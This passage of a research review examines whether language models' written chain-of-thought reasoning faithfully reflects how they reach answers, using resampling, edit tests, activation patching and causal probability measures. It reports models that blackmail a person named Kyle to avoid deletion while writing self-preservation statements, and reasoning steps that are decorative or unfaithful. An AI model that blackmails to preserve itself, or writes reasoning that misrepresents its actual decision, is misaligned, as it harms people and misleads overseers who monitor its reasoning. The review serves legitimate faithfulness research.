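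Macar and colleagues measure how hard an idea is to remove, which they call its resilience. They resample the trace from the original sentence onwards and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they resample again from that new sentence. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

They also define two measures of importance. Let S be the original sentence, T the sentence that replaces it, A the outcome with S in place and A′ the outcome after resampling. Then:

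- Counterfactual importance = D_KL[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)]
- Counterfactual++ importance = D_KL[p(A′ | neither T nor any later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The ordinary importance measure requires only that the immediate replacement have a different meaning, whereas Counterfactual++ importance requires that the original idea not reappear anywhere in the rest of the trace.

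Under the ordinary measure, all types of sentence in the blackmail traces seemed about equally important. Under the stricter measure, counterfactual++, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome with a 50% chance, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

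Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are probably justifications added afterwards, not causes of the blackmail. This finding covers only the sentences in the trace. The model still learns from the emails that it faces deletion, and that information could influence the plan even if the trace never mentions survival. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they observe the model only from outside, and don't claim to have settled whether it acts to preserve itself.

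### What filtering does to the comparison

Resampling avoids unnatural text, but filtering the samples by meaning creates another problem because it also selects which contexts are included.

Suppose half of all continuations are hostile and half are cooperative, with blackmail in 80% of the hostile ones and 20% of the cooperative ones, so the overall blackmail rate is 50%. Suppose also that a statement about survival affects neither hostility nor blackmail, but reappears in 90% of hostile continuations and 10% of cooperative ones. If an experimenter keeps only the traces without the statement, 90% of them are cooperative and the blackmail rate falls to 26%, which makes the statement look important even though it has no effect.

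The resilience procedure resamples from each place where the idea returns, which should reduce this bias because it discards fewer traces. Some bias may remain, since the procedure still discards traces where the idea never goes away. The bias seems unlikely to explain the near-zero scores for self-preservation, because in cases like this one it makes a sentence look more important. The high scores for plans are less reliable, because a trace that never contains anything like a plan to threaten Kyle will almost certainly end without a threat.

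Insertions have a similar problem. On-policy insertions of doubt are sampled from the model and then filtered, so they can only come from positions where the model sometimes expresses doubt. Doubt may well have more effect at those positions. A handwritten sentence can go anywhere, including places where nothing would have changed the model's answer. It would be fairer to compare the two methods only at positions where both are possible.

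Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in the blackmail traces, so a trace of 50 sentences would need 5,000. They consider the method better suited to research than to monitoring a model as it works.

### Edits with a known consequence

With free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what answer an edited text supports. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this by choosing tasks in which the model fills in a structure and a fixed rule turns that structure into a decision. Every edit then has exactly one correct consequence. They used four benchmarks:

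- In RiceChem, the model marks a chemistry student's answer against a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and those answers determine whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.
- In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table, and the result of the query is the decision.
- In CRUXEval, it lists the values of variables as a short Python program runs, and these values determine the program's output.

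The twelve models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. They placed the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to add the decision. In one example, a model marked seven checklist items as true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model correctly lowered the grade to 6. Leaving the rest of the structure unchanged does little harm in a checklist, because one item rarely follows from another.

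They first measured how often a decision matched the model's own structure, then how often it matched both before and after the edit. Averaging their results over all twelve models gives these figures:

| Benchmark | Matched before the edit (%) | Matched before and after (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63 | 46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| TabFact | 29 | 22 | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 23 | 24 |

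The gap is small on TabFact mainly because few decisions matched before the edit. Of the decisions that did match, about 75% still matched after the edit on TabFact, compared with 72% on RiceChem, 65% on AVeriTeC and 49% on CRUXEval.

Larger models did not always follow their structures more closely. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B's decisions matched its own trace 74% of the time, but only 16% matched both before and after the edit. For the smallest Qwen model, the drop was smaller, from 26% to 13%. The program remains in the prompt, so a model that can work out the output directly can answer without relying much on the trace. On RiceChem, where the grade has to come from counting checklist items, the same drop was just 6 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

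Somov and colleagues compared corrections, which replaced a wrong structure with the right one, and counterfactual edits, which introduced an error into a correct structure. Models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The asymmetry was strongest on RiceChem and TabFact and weakest on AVeriTeC. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting a model's answer is easier than repairing it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a model's mistakes by editing its checklist. However, corrections apply only to items that the model got wrong, which are probably harder, and this could account for some of the asymmetry.

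A model might also fail because it applies the rule badly, for instance by miscounting. To test this, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to a software tool that applied the rule. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, which they take as evidence that much of it came from difficulty with the rule. But the tool receives only the structure, so it also blocks the direct route from the question to the answer, and a model that had been bypassing its structure would improve just as much. On CRUXEval, Somov and colleagues favour bypassing as the explanation.

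Perhaps the models treated the edited structure as an error in the prompt. Telling them that someone might have altered it, and that they should trust it over the original question, had mixed results. With the strongest version of this instruction, the share of Qwen3-8B's decisions that matched the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the model to prefer responses that followed edits raised the RiceChem figure to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share of matching decisions at 29%, so a model can become much better at a task without becoming more likely to follow edits to its written structure.

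### Who can run these tests

Checking whether reasoning mentions a hint requires only the text. Replacement tests also require the experimenter to supply text that the model treats as its own reasoning and have the model continue from it. Lanham and colleagues also used the probability of each answer option, though repeated sampling can estimate this. Somov and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights because most closed models do not allow this degree of control.

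According to their documentation from late 2026, the three leading American developers don't allow it through their public interfaces. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that they can send back but not edit. Somov and colleagues inserted their structures by writing the start of the model's reply, but Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also reject requests that do this.

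OpenAI also provides only summaries and encrypted reasoning, including for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8, describes a similar arrangement and tells developers to return thought blocks unchanged.

Encryption alone would not rule out every mediation experiment. A researcher could in principle keep the encrypted reasoning, without being able to read it, and change the question before it. This is the pairing that the natural direct effect requires. The interfaces for the newest models prevent this too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now checks whether the text before a block of reasoning has changed, and if it has, the request fails unless the user agrees to drop the reasoning. The rule covers all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 for several slightly older models.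 From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface removes reasoning if a user edits the text before it.

Both companies say these restrictions protect against distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's outputs. Anthropic says that users could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. The restrictions also block faithfulness research, although they were not aimed at it.

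Asking a closed model to write its steps in the visible answer is a poor substitute for testing its hidden reasoning. Users can't turn off hidden reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the visible steps may only restate work the model has already done there. Anthropic also warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning. Replacement tests on the strongest closed models therefore depend on the developers or on outsiders they give deeper access.

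## Does intervening on the reasoning change how the model uses it?

Every replacement test assumes that the rest of the system works as it did before the edit. In the aspirin example, the assumption is that two tablets act the same way whether the patient took them for a headache or on a doctor's orders. Editing the reasoning doesn't alter a language model's weights, but the model may have several ways of reaching an answer, and the edit may affect which one it uses.

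Suppose a model solving the cafeteria problem normally takes the 3 from "23 − 20 = 3" in its own text and adds 6. An experimenter changes the 3 to a 5. The 5 conflicts with the numbers beside it, so the model goes back to the question, works out 3 again and answers 9. Since the answer is unchanged, the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model never used the written 3. The model had been using that number and stopped only because the edit made it wrong.

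A full mediation analysis can fail for the same reason. Suppose a model copies its answer from the reasoning whenever the reasoning fits the question, and otherwise works from the question alone. Changing the 23 apples to 33 changes the correct answer from 9 to 19. The probability that the model answers 19 is 0 in the original run and 1 in the changed run. In the crossed cells the reasoning doesn't fit, so the model follows the question, and the probability is 1 for the changed question with the original reasoning and 0 for the reverse. The direct effect is therefore 1, and the indirect effect and the interaction are both 0. A model that never read its reasoning would produce the same four numbers, so publishing all four cells would not reveal that the first model copied its answer from the reasoning in both ordinary runs.

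### The forced speaker

A 2024 thought experiment puts a person in the model's position. An experimenter asks which language most people in Paris speak, then switches on a machine that controls the person's voice. The person hears themselves say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the main language of Paris is therefore... The experimenter switches the machine off just before the last word. The person can now finish with "Italian", which fits the forced words, or "French", which is true.

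An honest person would presumably say "French". A test that equates faithfulness with following the preceding text would mark that answer as unfaithful. But the person would never have chosen the false premise, so the answer mainly shows how they deal with a falsehood someone else imposed, and is weak evidence about how they reason in their own words.

It is still some evidence, because anyone who can say "French" at that moment already knew the answer, and so probably would not have reached it through an explanation they gave freely either. The argument is stronger when a model can spot an error but could not have found the answer without writing. In a long calculation, it might see that 23 − 20 is not 5, redo that step, and still need the written results of all the others.

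In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open reasoning models whether someone had modified their reasoning. They edited half of the traces, so chance accuracy was 50%. Without a warning that edits were possible, the models performed at chance. With a warning, their accuracy was generally only modestly above chance. On two of the three test sets, this was mostly true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. The models were much better at locating an irrelevant step when told that the researchers had inserted one, with success rates from 42.5% to 89.5% on a set of academic questions.

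These results count against the idea that models generally recognise tampering and can report it. They don't rule out a change in how a model processes the text, because a model can respond to an edit that it fails to report. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models invented text favouring an option they normally reject, on questions such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. When the invented text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. In 25% of cases it moved back but still said, when asked, that the text was its own. These questions have no factually correct answer, so a commitment to the truth can't fully explain why models depart from inserted text.

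Reasoning models also seem to recover well from errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that nine open-weight models usually still reached the right answer after seven kinds of edit to their reasoning. All nine models had already solved every problem used in the test, so they were able to redo the work. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" played a central part in recovery. Some edits made the reasoning more than three times as long, and if a model writes that much more to get back to its original answer, the edited step clearly affected it.

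### Three-digit addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested directly whether editing a model's reasoning changes the process the edit is meant to measure. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add two three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model may be able to do it without written steps, so it is unclear whether it uses the steps it writes.

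The model's wording varied from run to run, so the researchers built 256 standardised traces that differed only in the numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then adds each part in turn ("111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546"). It then states the sum and repeats it in a reminder to output only that number. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number and looked at the next result the model wrote. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that relies on the text should write 641 next.

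On average across five steps, the model's result matched the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total from the last sum into the next sentence, it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the original total otherwise. Kang and colleagues at first interpret this to mean that the model had determined its answer independently of the written steps in at least half of cases, but their later experiments make that interpretation doubtful.

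In the second experiment, the model wrote the rest of the trace freely after the edit. Two people labelled 60 continuations, which came from five addition problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| Category | What the model did after the edit | Labelled by people (%) | Labelled by judge model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Openly acknowledged the error and fixed it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
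| Follow through | Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Recovery | Added an extra step that made the error harmless | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Override | Reasoned to a wrong total, then gave the right one | 13.3 | 6.0 |

In one recovery, the original trace split 175 into 100, 70 and 5. After the researchers changed the 100 to 500, the model wrote "252 + 500 − 325", which equals the correct total, 427. Kang and colleagues regard recovery and override as justification of an answer the model already had, and the other two as signs of genuine reasoning. They adjusted the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with the human labels on 57 of the 60 continuations, so that agreement isn't an independent check of the judge's accuracy.

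The final answer changes only when the model follows through on the edit. Comparing final answers alone, as Lanham and colleagues did in their mistake test, would therefore count 96.7% of the hand-labelled continuations as unaffected by the edit, including all those in which the model openly corrected the error. Corrections are also ambiguous, because the model may have found the error by checking the sum, or because the edited number didn't lead to an answer it had already worked out.

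### One copy or both

The number 511 appears twice in the trace, as the result of one sum and the start of the next. When Kang and colleagues changed only the first copy, the next result changed to match in 9.4% of runs. It did so in 21.1% of runs when they changed only the second copy, and in every run when they changed both. Similarly, the final answer never matched a change to the last mention of the total alone, but matched a change to the last two mentions 99.2% of the time.

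A model that did not use the running total would have ignored the paired edit too. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the two copies when they match. When the copies differ, the model seems mostly to calculate the running total from the numbers in the question, and this kind of fallback makes an edit test misleading.

When both copies are changed, the trace falsely states that 111 + 400 = 611, and the model still adds 30 to 611. The forced speaker, by contrast, would reject a false premise however often the machine repeated it. The mismatch between the copies seems to affect the model's next number more than the false arithmetic does. Kang and colleagues don't report whether the model would have caught the mistake later if it had continued freely.

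### Getting past the early layers

If the model detects a problem and then changes how it uses the number, an edit made after detection should have more effect. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second sum, where the model adds 30 to 511. They left the text unchanged and used activation patching to replace the hidden state at the number's position, one layer at a time, with the state from a run with a different number. The model mostly gave the result that matched the replacement when they patched a layer from 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original result when they patched any other layer.

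They suggest that the early layers check the number, and that the model has already computed a result by the late layers. The failure in the late layers is unsurprising, since a replacement there comes too late to affect that result. The contrast between the early and middle layers is more informative, but it has another possible explanation. The replacement states came from traces in which the other number was correct, so by the middle layers they may have contained other information too, perhaps about the sum to come.

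The last experiment dealt with attention patterns, which record how much information a model draws from each earlier position in the text as it processes a given one. Kang and colleagues recorded the patterns from 20 other, unedited addition problems, then forced the model to use them while it processed the 256 edited traces. As a control, they did the same with patterns from edited versions of the 20 problems.

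| Attention while processing the edited trace | Result matched the edit (%) |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1 |
| Frozen to patterns from unedited runs | 73.3 |
| Frozen to patterns from edited runs | 14.7 |

The control makes this persuasive. Both frozen conditions impose attention patterns from other problems, so the disruption caused by freezing can't by itself explain the gap between 73.3% and 14.7%. The edit evidently changes where the model attends, and that change reduces the influence of the edited number.

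Freezing attention is itself an intervention and may disturb the model. At the first sum, frozen attention sometimes led the model to output seemingly random numbers. At the step that copies the total, the model followed the edit less often under both kinds of frozen pattern than with free attention. Kang and colleagues suspect that freezing damages the model's mechanisms generally, and that the original answer survives at the copying step because more mechanisms support it. The 73.3% therefore measures what the model does when forced to read an edited trace as if it were an ordinary one, not how often it relies on the step in ordinary runs.

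The evidence supports a change of mechanism at this step, although "change" may be too strong a word. A fixed rule, such as "use the running total if both copies agree, and otherwise work from the question", could produce much the same results. The output probabilities also suggest that both routes are often active at once and that the edit shifts the balance between them. Either way, the low rate of 21.1% comes from a situation that seldom arises when the model writes its own trace.

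The findings may not apply widely. The attention result was clearest for one step of one task, and most other steps showed weaker patterns or none. Kang and colleagues repeated the first experiment with two other prompts and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and there the model nearly always followed the edit at some steps and nearly always ignored it at others. They repeated the layer experiment with one of those prompts and found a similar pattern, but they again used GPT-OSS-20B.

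Researchers had already found a similar problem in smaller components of language models. When they disable one component, others may take over its function, which is called self-repair and makes the disabled component look less important than it was. An intervention can also activate a normally dormant pathway and make an unimportant component look important.

### Telling lost reliance from no reliance

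When a single edit to a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may never have relied on that step, or it may have stopped relying on it once the edit made it wrong. Changing every copy of a value is a better test because the copies still agree, which removes one sign of an error. Similarly, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* that GPT-4, a much older model, recovered from a calculation error least often when they repeated the error later in the text. But making the false value consistent may also lead a model to rely on the text more than it usually does.

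Another test is to make an edit more or less conspicuous, which should make no difference if the model never used the edited step. Yee and colleagues inserted wrong numbers into solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B had written for math word problems. All three models recovered more often when the number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. They also recovered more often when the researchers had scrambled ten characters earlier in the text, without changing any numbers. The scrambling left the argument intact, so the same kind of error had less influence only because the surrounding text looked unreliable. This is hard to explain if the models ignored the step.

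On-policy replacements, which are sentences the model might have written itself, also help because they contain fewer signs of interference, but they can still contradict the question. An experimenter could also hide the question's numbers once the reasoning is complete, so that the model can't solve the problem again from the question. If its answer then followed the edit, that would show that the model can use the edited step, though it might do so only because it no longer had the original numbers.

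Observing unedited runs would be better, but a signal that researchers can read from a model may not be one the model uses. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. Given one wrong trace and one correct one, the classifier ranked them correctly about 95% of the time, even though the model expressed almost as much confidence in its wrong traces as in its correct ones. Four attempts to use the signal to improve the reasoning brought little or no gain, and one of them, which mixed in hidden states from correct traces, reduced accuracy from 65% to zero.

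Kang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked for traces of an edit in the hidden states. When they subtracted a direction associated with backtracking, which they interpret as doubt, the model followed the edit 56.6% of the time, up from 21.1%. Subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited states had almost no similarity to the backtracking direction, so they consider the result inconclusive. The intervention does not establish that doubt was why the model had stopped following the edited number.

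## When is written reasoning necessary or sufficient for an answer?

Changing a number in a reasoning trace, as Kang and colleagues did, tests whether the answer follows the text. It doesn't test whether the model needed the text, or whether the text would have led the model to the right answer when it would otherwise have failed. Natural direct and indirect effects don't test this either, because they compare the reasoning written for two versions of a question. Pearl's 1999 paper *Probabilities of causation* defined separate measures for how necessary and how sufficient a cause is. The motive was partly legal, since courts usually require a plaintiff to show necessity, meaning that the defendant's action more probably than not caused the harm.

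### Three probabilities

Here the cause is the written reasoning and the outcome is a correct answer, though any chosen answer would do.

- The probability of necessity (PN) starts from cases where the model had the reasoning and answered correctly. It is the probability that the model would have answered incorrectly without the reasoning.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from cases where the model lacked the reasoning and answered incorrectly. It is the probability that the model would have answered correctly with the reasoning.
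- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) covers all cases. It is the probability that the model would answer correctly with the reasoning and incorrectly without it.

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, use the example that a whole number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. For the numbers from 1 to 400, divisibility by 3 has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1, because no multiple of 6 would remain one without it. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.50, because making a number divisible by 3 makes it divisible by 6 only if the number is even. They also calculated both values from GPT-4's answers to real and hypothetical questions about these numbers, and got a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. Their test concerns how well a model reasons about necessity, and doesn't address whether its answers depend on the steps it has written.

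Two causes can be equally necessary but differ greatly in sufficiency. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) considers a fire that needed both a struck match and oxygen. Each has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1. But oxygen is almost always present, so striking a match is almost always enough, whereas adding oxygen to a room rarely starts a fire because people rarely strike matches. Like the oxygen, the first line of a long calculation may be necessary for everything after it, but giving that line to a model that can't do the rest won't produce the answer.

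### The same reasoning, two verdicts

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly with its own reasoning, 90% with no reasoning, and 10% when an experimenter supplies a misleading trace. Write a for the accuracy with the reasoning and b for the accuracy with whatever replaces it. Under two assumptions explained below, the formulas are simple:

- PNS = a − b
- PN = (a − b) ÷ a
- PS = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

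| Compared with | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Misleading trace | 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.89 | 0.85 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.94 | 0.85 |

Both rows use the same model and the same reasoning. When the alternative was no reasoning, the reasoning was necessary for about one in twenty correct answers and would have corrected half of the errors made without it. When the alternative was the misleading trace, the reasoning was necessary for nearly nine in ten correct answers.

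The verdicts differ because, as in the replacement tests, the result depends on what replaces the reasoning. In this example, the model can often answer correctly with no reasoning. The misleading trace pushes it towards a wrong answer, so the high PN in the second row reflects the harm from the misleading trace as much as the help from the original reasoning. A claim that reasoning was "necessary" therefore means little unless it specifies the replacement.

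### What the simple formulas assume

One assumption is that nothing affects both whether the reasoning is present and whether the answer is correct (no confounding). This holds if an experimenter runs every question with and without reasoning, but it may not hold in a collection of the model's past answers. If the model reasoned only on some questions, mostly hard ones, its accuracy could be lower with reasoning than without, even if reasoning always helps.

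The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means that adding the reasoning never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The following table shows two ways a model could score 95% with reasoning and 90% without it on 100 questions.

| Result | Reasoning never harms | Reasoning sometimes harms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both ways | 90 | 85 |
| Correct only with reasoning | 5 | 10 |
| Correct only without reasoning | 0 | 5 |
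| Wrong both ways | 5 | 0 |
| PN | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PS | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two columns are the extremes. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) proves that, without confounding, the simple formulas still give lower bounds when monotonicity may fail, with a lower bound of zero if a is smaller than b. The upper bounds replace a − b in each formula with the smaller of a and 1 − b. For the comparison with the misleading trace, PN therefore lies between 0.89 and 0.95, and PS between 0.94 and 1. The lower bound on PN also explains why courts often ask whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease, since PN must then be above 0.5.

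Reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on HellaSwag was 66% with reasoning and 71% without. The simple formula would give a PN of about −0.08. A probability can't be negative, so monotonicity must have failed on that task if the difference was more than chance. Monotonicity can also fail completely without any difference in the averages. In Pearl's example, a player guesses the result of a coin toss. Heads and tails have the same chance of winning, but every player who wins would have lost with the other guess, so the choice has a PN of 1 even though its average effect is zero.

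Studies of patients need such assumptions to get a single number, but an experimenter can ask a language model the same question both ways. Under greedy decoding, the first four rows of the table are then simple counts, from which PN and PS can be calculated without assuming monotonicity. A study that reports only the two accuracy figures leaves out these counts.

When the model samples its answers randomly, the probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) depend on how one matches the random draws in the two conditions. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, show that treating the outcomes under different settings of a cause as independent gives such probabilities a unique value. They consider this assumption reasonable when researchers can observe everything that directly influences the outcome. That condition nearly holds for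 a single question with fixed reasoning text, since the text determines the answer probabilities and only the sampling is unobserved. If the model answers one question correctly 95% of the time with the reasoning and 90% of the time without it, independence gives a PN of 0.10 and a PS of 0.95, compared with 0.05 and 0.50 under monotonicity.

Independence shouldn't be assumed when averaging over many questions, because questions that are hard without reasoning are often hard with it too. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) derives estimates assuming either monotonicity or conditional independence, and warns that both assumptions may fail in practice.

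### When a used cause looks unnecessary

According to Pearl, PS assesses whether an active process can produce the effect, while PN emphasises the absence of other processes that could sustain it. A low PN may therefore reflect the presence of other processes more than it reflects the cause itself.

Suppose a model writes out the cafeteria sum and copies the 9 from its last line. If the experimenter removes the working, the model does the sum internally and still answers 9. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore zero, even though the model copied its answer from the text in the original run.

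The probability of sufficiency (PS) doesn't help with such an easy question, because it is defined only over cases where the model fails without the reasoning, and there may be none. An experimenter has to weaken the model's backup route to the answer or make the text conflict with it. Replacing the working with a misleading trace creates a conflict, since a model that copies from its text should copy the wrong total. But the addition experiments suggested that a model may switch to its backup route precisely because the text looks wrong. No single comparison distinguishes reasoning that the model used from reasoning that it could have used but didn't.

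This problem grows as models improve. A more capable model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so PN measured against a no-reasoning baseline will tend to fall even if the model has not changed how it uses its text.

### Removing steps that a solution can do without

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the three probabilities to shorten written reasoning. They define the sufficiency of a whole trace as the probability that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. They define the necessity of a single step as the probability that a correct answer would become wrong if an incorrect step replaced it and the model then rewrote everything after that step. The PNS of a step is the probability that the original trace gives the correct answer and the altered trace does not.

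If the original trace always gives the correct answer, the PNS is simply 1 minus the probability of a correct answer after the alteration. This needs no monotonicity assumption, because there are no wrong answers that the alteration could repair. The pruning algorithm uses this shortcut:

1. Check that the trace leads to the known correct answer, and prune it only if it does.
2. Take each step in turn, have a model write something different in its place, and have it continue to the end. Repeat this several times.
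3. Have a validating model score each new continuation for coherence and logic as well as for its final answer.
4. Subtract the average score from 1. Keep the step if the result is above a set threshold, and otherwise drop it.

For example, if the validating model fully accepts nine of ten continuations and rejects the other, the step scores 0.1 and the algorithm will probably drop it.

With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct writing both the traces and the continuations, and with prompts that asked for a change of meaning at each replaced step, the averages were:

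| Test set | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.1 | 2.3 | 90.0 | 95.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.7 | 3.0 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| AIME | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The large reduction in trace length on GSM8K suggests that most of what the model wrote there was dispensable. The higher accuracy is harder to interpret, because the algorithm prunes only traces that already succeed, so pruning alone can't increase the number of correct answers. Perhaps the gain came from new attempts at questions the model first got wrong. The AIME results fit this explanation, since accuracy on those competition problems rose by ten points while the traces hardly became shorter.

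Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned small reasoning models on 1,229 hand-checked pruned traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 37.6% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 43.2% after training on the unpruned versions. On MATH-500, training on the unpruned traces gave higher accuracy, 81.6% against 78.2%, but the model trained on pruned traces used an average of 33 steps instead of 55.

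The method is a sensible way to find useful steps, but it is much less suited to measuring faithfulness. It requires the correct answer and excludes traces that led the model to a wrong one, which are often the traces a supervisor would most like to understand. The validating model also judges the quality of the argument. If a continuation reaches the same answer by a poor argument, its low score makes the missing step look more necessary, even though the answer has not changed.

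The replacement steps also differ from those in the definition. Yu and colleagues define necessity by replacing a step with an incorrect one, but their prompts tell the model to continue solving the problem, so it will often find another valid route. Any such route lowers the original step's score. This is right for shortening a trace, because a step the model can do without wastes tokens, but a low score doesn't show that the model ignored the step when it was there.

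### "True" and "decorative" steps

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a test that allows for backup routes to an answer. It compares the model's answers with the one it gave after its own full trace, whether or not that one was correct, so it suits faithfulness better than a test based on accuracy does.

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways a step can contribute to an answer. In an "and" relationship, the answer depends on both the step and the steps before it, so altering the step alone changes the answer. In an "or" relationship, either the step or the earlier steps are enough. A typical example is a line that checks an earlier result. Altering the check changes little while the earlier result is intact, so a test of necessity alone would wrongly label the check as unused.

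They therefore test each step twice, by adding small random amounts to the numbers in the text. The necessity test leaves the earlier steps intact and compares the original step with an altered copy. The sufficiency test makes the same comparison after altering all the earlier steps. Each time, the trace stops right after the step, a cue asks for the final result, and the researchers record the probability of the reference answer. An invented example for a checking step shows the calculation:

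| Earlier steps | Step intact | Step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The True-Thinking Score is the average of the absolute values of the two differences, which is 0.305 here. The necessity test alone would have given 0.01. The two differences are between probabilities and are not Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS), which also condition on what happened. Because the score ignores signs, a step that pushes the model away from its final answer counts as much as one that supports it.

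Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mainly on mathematics. They call a step "decorative" if it has minimal influence, which for their main counts means a score of 0.005 or less. On the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. For the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, steps on AIME problems had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

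High and low scores alternated within the same trace, which suggests that a trace can mix steps that contribute to the answer with steps that contribute little. Some low-scoring steps appeared to be self-corrections. About 12% of the self-checking steps in one Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005. In some cases the model had written a correct check, but when the researchers altered the numbers before it, the model followed the altered numbers and answered wrongly. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on the check to catch errors.

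When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, accuracy stayed close to its original level, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is one third. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell from 349 tokens to 279.

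"Decorative" may still be too strong a word for many of these steps. An essential early step can score close to zero because the trace stops right after the step under test. Suppose a calculation needs ten steps, and the model can't guess the result after the first. The probability of the final answer is then near zero whether or not the first step is intact, so both differences are too. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, as one would expect if this happens often. The deletion experiment partly addresses this concern, but a later line may repeat an early result that was deleted.

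Altering a step by changing its numbers works for arithmetic, but a step that chooses a method may contain few numbers, and changing them would leave the choice intact. In the sufficiency test, the unaltered step contradicts the altered lines before it. Kang and colleagues found that conflicting copies of a number can make a model rely on the question instead, so a low sufficiency score may be partly due to this conflict.

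Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states for high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They subtracted the average for low-scoring steps from the average for high-scoring ones, then added the difference to the hidden states of an altered step that the model had been ignoring. The model then often adopted the error in that step. Subtracting the difference instead often made the model ignore an altered step that had misled it. The model could therefore use at least some of the steps it had ignored, but had given them little weight.

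### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

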